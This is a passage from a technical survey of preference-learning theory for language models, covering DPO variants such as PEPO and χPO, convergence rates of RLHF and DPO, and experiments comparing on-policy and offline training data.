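In the one-parameter example, the supervised term stops the drift towards C. With α = 1 on the preferred response B, training settles at θ ≈ 0.9, where B has a probability of 0.30 and C has 0.49. With α = 0.1, C still has a probability of 0.86. The term limits how much probability recorded responses lose, but it provides no information about which unrecorded responses are bad.

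Earlier work proved a single-policy guarantee for this method when the policy class is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two of its policies. Language models don't have this property, and Huang and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail without it.

### Data from another source

Developers often train on responses that other models wrote, so the responses in the data do not follow the distribution π_ref. A policy can then stay close to π_ref and still put much of its probability on responses with hardly any labels.

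Rashidinejad and Tian construct such a case with three responses. The data cover the best response well, but a poor one appears only about once on average. It appears exactly once with probability about 1/e, and it then has a 0.27 chance of beating a response whose reward is higher by 1. So about 10% of the time, the only evidence on the poor response is a misleading win. DPO, IPO and χPO (for β up to 1/3) then lose more than 0.15 in expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, however large the dataset is. This doesn't contradict χPO's guarantee, which requires data from π_ref.

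The reverse error makes a good starting model worse. If a response that π_ref rightly favours appears in only one comparison and loses it by chance, these methods and DPO with a supervised term all lower its probability. Rashidinejad and Tian propose using a more pessimistic objective and gradually adjusting labels that look unreliable. Their method beat DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.

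*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) replaces distance from π_ref with disagreement between models. Its method, PEPO, splits the dataset into L parts and trains a slightly conservative version of DPO on each. PEPO then gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any of the L policies assigns it, after a correction for each policy's average implicit reward. Without that correction, two policies that assign responses A, B and C probabilities of (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) have minimums of (0.2, 0.3, 0.1), which rescale to (0.33, 0.50, 0.17). C keeps little probability because only one policy favours it.

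For tabular policies with Bradley–Terry labels and bounded rewards, the loss in J relative to any comparison policy is at most of order

√( C·e^R·|X|·|Y|² / N )

apart from logarithmic and polynomial factors. C is now coverage by the unknown data distribution, N is the number of pairs, and |X| and |Y| are the numbers of prompts and responses. The algorithm needs to know neither C nor the distribution. But with more than 10⁵¹ possible ten-token responses, the bound says nothing useful about a language model. The theorem would also call for over 800 policies, whereas the experiments needed two or three.

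Those experiments used UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many models. DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose for a few epochs and then dropped, and stopping at the best validation loss did not select the best checkpoint. PEPO's win rate levelled off instead. At each method's best epoch, the win rates against the initial model were:

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
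| Llama-3-8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

These runs combined the policies token by token, an approximation that the theorem doesn't cover. PEPO also must run all L policies to generate text, and it doesn't produce a single model for further training. Barla and colleagues leave open whether any DPO-like method can have a single-policy guarantee for general policy classes when the data source is unknown. Disagreement among the policies may not be enough for such a guarantee, because policies that start from the same model share its representations and could all shift probability to the same bad response that isn't in the data.

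## Convergence rates and the effect of fresh samples

An optimum is useful only if training can get close to it with a feasible number of steps and labels. Both numbers depend on the shape of the objective and on whether fresh training data are sampled as the policy changes.

### The shapes of J and the DPO loss

J is concave in the response probabilities, but training adjusts logits, and the softmax between the two bends the function. To see how, keep only responses A and C from the running example, with β = 1. The policy then has one free number, the log-odds u = log(π(C)/π(A)). This is −0.916 at the reference policy and 1.084 at the target. The slope of J is

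dJ/du = π(A)·π(C)·( 1.084 − u )

| Log-odds of C over A | Slope of J | DPO's push towards C |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.003 | 0.880 |
| −4 | 0.090 | 0.837 |
| −1 | 0.410 | 0.402 |
| 1.084 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.012 | −0.118 |

The slope of J rises more than a hundredfold as u goes from −8 to −1, then falls. The slope of a concave function never increases with u, so J isn't concave in the logits. DPO's push doesn't depend on the policy generating C, and it falls steadily as u increases, as it must for a convex loss.

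A function that isn't concave can have false peaks where training gets stuck, but for a tabular policy J has none. Let θ* be the logits of π* and R the KL-shaped reward. Then

∇J·( θ* − θ ) = Var(R)/β

with the variance over responses from the current policy. At π_ref in the full running example, both sides are 0.61. The variance is positive unless R is the same for every response, which happens only at π*. The gradient therefore always points partly towards θ*.

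The same identity holds for *log-linear* policies, whose logits are log π_ref plus a weighted sum of d fixed features, provided some choice of weights gives π*. Without that condition, the gradient can be zero at policies other than π*, as it was at the reference policy in the one-parameter example where B and C had equal rewards.

### Linear convergence and its constant

An algorithm converges *linearly* if each step shrinks the error by at least a fixed factor. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved linear convergence for tabular policies trained with exact gradients and an entropy bonus. A KL penalty is an entropy bonus plus an extra reward of β·log π_ref(y), so the proof carries over.

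Let e(y) be the error r̂(y) − r(y) in the implicit reward, minus its average over responses. One ascent step with learning rate η changes the vector of errors to

e − ηβ·H·e, where H = diag(π) − π·πᵀ

The smallest non-zero eigenvalue of H is at least the probability of the least likely response. So if ηβ ≤ 1, each step multiplies the length of e by at most 1 − ηβ·min π(y). Since e never gets longer, the logits stay bounded, and the smallest probability stays above some constant c > 0. The shortfall in J therefore decays at least as fast as exp(−2ηβc·t), where t is the number of steps.

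In the running example with η = β = 1, the first step shortens e by 30%, more than the guaranteed 20%. Near π*, the slowest part of the error shrinks by 21% per step, so it halves every three steps. If π_ref were (0.998, 0.001, 0.001), halving would take about 190 steps. A small β also slows convergence, because it makes the target give poor responses tiny probabilities. For a language model, c can't exceed 10⁻⁵¹ even when responses are only ten tokens long, so a guarantee with that constant is useless in practice.

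Errors on responses that both π and π* almost never generate hardly affect J, so the guarantee is pessimistic about them, but it is not pessimistic when π* favours a response that the current policy almost never generates.

Without a penalty, convergence is slower still. Mei and colleagues prove that the shortfall in expected reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t and no faster. They also show that the starting point can greatly affect how long convergence takes. With rewards of (1, 0.9, 0.1), a policy that starts at (0.05, 0.01, 0.94) is close to optimal after 100 steps, while one that starts at (0.01, 0.05, 0.94) first moves towards the second-best action and needs more than 7,000 steps to move away from it. For problems with many steps per episode, *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes lower bounds showing that unregularised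 softmax policy gradient can take exponential time or longer.

### Log-linear policies

Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026), in *Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs*, extend the linear rate to log-linear policies with possibly continuous states and actions. They assume that the features can express the soft Q-function of every policy, up to a term that depends only on the state. The gradient is then the Fisher information matrix times the remaining error in the parameters, and the matrix's smallest eigenvalue plays the role of the smallest probability.

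That eigenvalue stays above zero if the parameters stay bounded. The proof shows that they do by using the fact that the objective never decreases under continuous-time gradient ascent. If the KL divergence from the reference goes to infinity whenever the parameters do, the penalty keeps them bounded. Trigonometric features satisfy this condition, but the "hat" functions common in engineering simulations do not.

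Language models don't satisfy this condition either, because the divergence has a finite maximum when there are finitely many responses and π_ref can generate all of them. In the running example, the maximum is 1.609, for the policy that always generates C. The theorem therefore extends the tabular result mainly to continuous actions, such as a robot's.

For finite response sets, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove a slower rate in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*. They study gradient ascent on J with known linear rewards and n training prompts, and show that all stationary points on the training prompts have the same value. If the prompts' features increasingly cover the feature space as n grows, the shortfall in J on new prompts after T steps is of order T^(−1/4) + n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors. With stochastic gradients the first term becomes T^(−1/8),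 so halving it takes 256 times as many steps.

### Comparing RLHF and DPO at a finite number of steps

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, give rates for both methods with limited data and limited training. Labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the true reward is linear in d_R features, and π_ref and π* are log-linear in d_P features. With n comparisons and t steps, the shortfall has two parts, up to constants that depend on how well the data cover the features:

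| | From limited data | From limited training |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage RLHF | √(d_R/n) | (1 − 1/n)^t for the reward model, e^(−t)/β for the policy |
| DPO | d_P/(βn) | (1/β)·(1 − β/n)^t |

We measure performance by true expected reward, so the penalty also reduces both methods' performance by an amount of order β·KL(π_best‖π_ref), where π_best is the best unregularised policy.

With d_R = d_P = 1,000 and β = 0.1, RLHF has the smaller data term up to 100,000 comparisons, and DPO has the smaller one beyond that. This crossover is probably an artefact of the proofs. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* showed that both methods learn the same policy if the reward model and the policy use the same features. When the errors in the fitted reward are small, the shortfall β·KL(π‖π*) is about Var(error)/(2β), so RLHF's shortfall in J should fall in proportion to 1/n too. The difference between d_R and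 d_P is more meaningful than the crossover, because a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

With n = 10,000 comparisons and β = 0.1, the training term in DPO's bound shrinks by a factor of e only once every 100,000 steps. But averaging a loss over more pairs doesn't generally make it harder to minimise, so the rate's dependence on n is probably also an artefact.

RLHF's e^(−t) rate is for a variant of the natural policy gradient, and it requires the features of all possible responses to the training prompts to be linearly independent. The policy is then effectively tabular on those prompts. For one-hot features, the update reduces to the ordinary policy gradient, so the rate must also depend on the constant c from Mei and colleagues' proof, which e^(−t) omits. These results establish that both methods can converge exponentially, but not which would converge first on a real model,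 even though RLHF's rate looks much faster.

### How the choice of pairs affects DPO's speed

Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, ask which pairs make DPO converge fastest. They take a tabular policy that starts at π_ref, rewards between 0 and 1, and exact gradients. If the pairs are uniform over all K responses, a step with their learning rate changes each implicit reward to

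r̂(y) + (4/K)·Σ_y′ ( σ(Δr) − σ(Δr̂) )

If the logistic function had a slope of ¼ everywhere, one step would remove the whole error. But its slope is lower for larger gaps, so each step leaves a fraction of the error. Shi and colleagues prove that after T steps the error in every gap is at most 0.588^T. They also give an example with three responses in which convergence is no faster than linear.

Their corrected sampler replaces the factor 4 with 1/σ′(Δr̂), the same correction that PILAF applies to pairs from the current policy. The first-order error then cancels, and the remaining error is roughly proportional to the square of the previous one. This is *quadratic* convergence, with a bound of 0.611^(2^T − 1). Halving the rewards in the running example to (0, 0.5, 1) brings them within the theorem's range, and gives these errors in the gap between C and A:

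| Steps | Uniform pairs | Corrected sampler |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| 2 | 0.0088 | 0.00055 |
| 3 | 0.0014 | 0.00000005 |

Noise removes most of this advantage. If the scaled gradient has noise of size s, the corrected sampler reaches a root-mean-square error of 14s after about log(1/s) steps, provided it also discards some pairs with very large implicit gaps. Linear convergence would also reach that level in about log(1/s) steps. The theorem requires s to be below 1/576. In the three-response example, making the noise that small would take at least 1.3 million labels per step. Shi and colleagues have no guarantee for uniform sampling with noise and leave the question open.

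Nobody can sample uniformly from all the responses a language model could write, so the practical version, like PILAF, mixes ordinary pairs from the current policy with contrasting ones. In the experiments, one reward model labelled every pair and also judged the results. These are the win rates against the initial model after three rounds, on test prompts from two datasets:

| Source of the pairs | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
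|---|---|---|
| Both from π_ref | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| Both from the current policy | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| One from each | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| Corrected mixture | 80.7% | 84.4% |

Every row uses the same loss and labeller, so this comparison isolates the effect of sampling better than most. Sampling from the current policy instead of π_ref gained 5.0 and 4.5 points. The correction added 2.4 and 0.9 points, but the 0.9 is within the variation between training runs.

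### Coverage that improves during training

Shi and colleagues' rates are for exact gradients, which include the preference probability for every pair, so they don't measure how many labels are needed. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) account for the number of labels in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. In each round of their algorithm, the current policy generates n pairs, a labeller compares them, and DPO fits a new policy to that batch alone. The reference policy stays fixed.

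Their version of coverage, the match between the data and the responses that π* favours, concerns the features of a log-linear policy. Let V(π) be the covariance matrix of the features over responses from π. The coverage of π* by π is the smallest number C for which

V(π*) ⪯ C·V(π)

so no combination of features varies more than C times as much under π* as under the sampling policy. Suppose that π_ref in the running example were (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and π* were uniform. Comparisons of B with C would be very rare, and C would be 33. A policy of (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) would already reduce it to 1.3.

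The theorem assumes that:

- labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly
- the policy class contains π*, with parameters of length at most R
- the features vary in every direction under π*
- coverage worsens in a regular way as the policy moves away from π*.

Let r_k be the distance between the current parameters and those of π*, and let C(r) be the worst coverage of any policy within distance r. A fit to n pairs has a squared error of order 1/n on responses like those in the batch. Transferring that error to the responses π* favours multiplies it by the coverage, so, apart from constants,

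r_{k+1}² ≈ C(r_k)/n

A smaller distance means better coverage, which makes the next batch more informative. The general upper bound C(r) ≤ e^(2r) gives a numerical illustration. Start at a distance of 3, where this bound is 403, and use batches of n = 403:

| Round | Distance before | Coverage of the batch | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 403 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 7.4 | 0.135 |
| 3 | 0.135 | 1.3 | 0.057 |
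| 4 | 0.057 | 1.1 | 0.053 |

If all four batches came from the initial policy, the coverage would stay at 403 and the final distance would be 0.5. Offline training would need about 143,000 pairs to reach a distance of 0.053, compared with 1,612 here.

Kim and colleagues prove that some offline problems really are this hard. To reach a distance of ε, any method that sees only pairs from the initial policy needs at least of order C/ε² of them in the worst case, where C is now the coverage C(R) at the start. This applies to reward models as well as DPO. With β of order 1/R and the dimension not too large, the on-policy method needs a total of order

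max( R²/ε², C·log(R/ε) )

The summary at the start of the paper gives only the second term. The first also matters because labels are noisy even with perfect coverage, which is why progress stalls near 0.05 in the table. Sampling on-policy removes C from the 1/ε² term. For very small ε, the reduction approaches a factor of C/R², which can be very large because C can grow exponentially with R.

Even with on-policy sampling, the first batch must contain enough good responses to learn from, so n has to be at least of order C. The full bound on the batch size also includes a factor of at least roughly 2,800·d², which is 28 million for 100 features. A developer can therefore use the theorem to understand why fresh batches help, but not to decide how many labels to buy. The theorem also depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption. With cyclic preferences, the same kind of training can oscillate.

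In this analysis, if coverage grows fast enough with distance, the best schedule has a large batch at the start, smaller ones in the middle, and a large one at the end. The early batches compensate for poor coverage, and the last averages out label noise.

### A design that needs two rounds

Kim and colleagues also describe a way to avoid the initial overhead. They draw half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed *G-optimal design*, a distribution chosen to minimise the largest variance of any predicted reward. For a single prompt and a tabular policy, this design is uniform sampling.

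In the first round, the design half makes the fitted policy reasonably accurate everywhere, so samples from that policy cover π* well. In the second round, those samples reduce the error on responses that are likely under π*. With β of order 1/R, two rounds of about d·R²/ε² pairs are enough, and C doesn't appear in the bound. The error in this theorem is weighted by the features' covariance under π*, so it isn't directly comparable with the distance above.

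Computing the design requires a pass over every prompt and every possible response. The design may also include responses that no current model would write. The experiments don't test it, so for language models it is mainly useful as an argument for diverse initial data.

### Fresh samples in language-model training

Evidence that online methods perform better predates this theory. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, reported that online methods clearly outperformed offline ones, and that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could convincingly explain the gap by itself. Offline training produced policies that were better at classifying pairs but worse at generating responses. This is consistent with the earlier result that DPO with a fixed dataset corrects errors on the dataset's pairs rather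 than on pairs sampled from the policy.

Kim and colleagues tested on-policy DPO by training a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, with a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model labelling the pairs. The model kept improving when it trained on new pairs in each of five rounds. When it instead trained for five epochs on the first round's pairs, it improved early on, then got worse after the first epoch.

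They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback with several losses. One is DPO with soft labels, which uses the preference probability implied by a reward model instead of a single label. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the initial model scored 32.0%:

| Loss | Fixed pairs | Fresh pairs each round |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3% | 45.4% |
| DPO with soft labels | 36.5% | 44.0% |
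| REBEL | 33.9% | 42.9% |

Training on fresh pairs raised the score by between 4 and 9 points for each loss. The three losses differ by up to 7.4 points on fixed pairs but only 2.5 on fresh ones. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because REBEL used different values of β and ran for five rounds instead of three. REBEL's score peaked at 43.8% in the third round and then fell, which Kim and colleagues had predicted because REBEL moves its reference policy every round. A version that subtracts the implicit reward already learned was still improving in the fifth round, when it reached 44.1%.

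REBEL and soft labels should have an advantage on fresh pairs because they use the reward model's scores directly, which avoids the noise of sampled labels. Kim and colleagues prove that the error of such methods can fall as 1/n instead of 1/√n, down to a floor set by the reward model's own errors. The table shows no such advantage, but there is no sampling noise to avoid when the reward model always picks the higher-scoring response.

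*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), by Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, gives the most direct comparison with policy-gradient training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied s, the number of training steps between updates of the model that generates the responses. Online DPO has s = 1, and offline DPO never updates that model. An automatic checker supplied the rewards for mathematics problems, and a reward model supplied them for ordinary user requests.

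| Method | Math500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 47.4% | 23.7% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 28.8% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9% | 35.1% | – |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2% | 31.4% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 32.9% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 33.6% | 75.2% |

The first two columns are accuracies on competition mathematics, and the last is a length-controlled win rate judged by GPT-4. Switching from offline to online DPO raised the score by 5.0 points on Math500 and 29.9 on AlpacaEval 2. Replacing online DPO with GRPO lowered it by 0.6 and 7.9 points. On both tasks, therefore, the switch to online sampling had a much larger effect than the change of loss.

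Two further tests on mathematics changed only the form of the loss. One averaged the DPO loss over every pair of a right and a wrong answer, so that DPO used the whole group of responses, as GRPO does. The other added the GRPO loss to that average. Neither made a substantial difference. Changing the loss did help in the REBEL experiment on summaries, but REBEL also used the size of the reward gaps, which right-or-wrong answers don't provide.

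The semi-online results suggest that the data need only be fairly recent. On mathematics, 100 steps between updates worked as well as one. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' analysis, in which a modest number of large batches is enough. Updating less often also saves time, because many machines can generate responses in parallel while training continues. However, on user requests, training with 100 steps between updates was too unstable to use, and 32 steps already made up a full pass through the data.

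Some of the online advantage may come from differences other than sampling. In some runs, Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference policy along with the generator, which weakens the constraint to stay close to the original model. Without these updates, response lengths could collapse in online training on mathematics, and performance fell. On user requests, responses grew longer during training because the reward model scored longer responses higher. Lanchantin and colleagues chose checkpoints by a length-normalised reward, and AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length, but neither correction is complete, so the 30-point gain on that benchmark is a less reliable measure of the effect of sampling than the 5-point gain on mathematics.

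### When on-policy data do not help

A policy's own samples are useful only if some of them are good. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, compared on-policy pairs with the existing responses in UltraFeedback, which many different models wrote. The same preference model relabelled both sets. They trained three models for two rounds with DPO and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

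| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B (fine-tuned only) | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Existing responses | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| On-policy | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Existing, then existing | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Existing, then on-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

Llama-3 did better with its own responses at every stage. In the first round, Zephyr gained more than twice as much from the other models' responses as from its own. In the second, its own responses added 12.5 points and the other models' added 3.0. Phi-2 never did better with its own responses, though all its changes were under two points and may be partly noise.

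Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. A model first needs diverse responses to learn what the preferences are, then high-quality ones to refine its behaviour. They propose a test for when to switch, which compares whether the existing responses or the model's own are closer to the text that the preferences favour.

Coverage gives a similar explanation. Kim and colleagues' lower bound applies to pairs generated by the initial policy. For pairs from another source, the relevant coverage is that source's, and stronger models may cover π* far better than a weak policy does. Zephyr's first round on existing responses could therefore have served the same purpose as the large first batch in the theory, and produced a policy whose own samples were worth labelling. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through preference training before these experiments, so its samples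 were worth labelling from the start.
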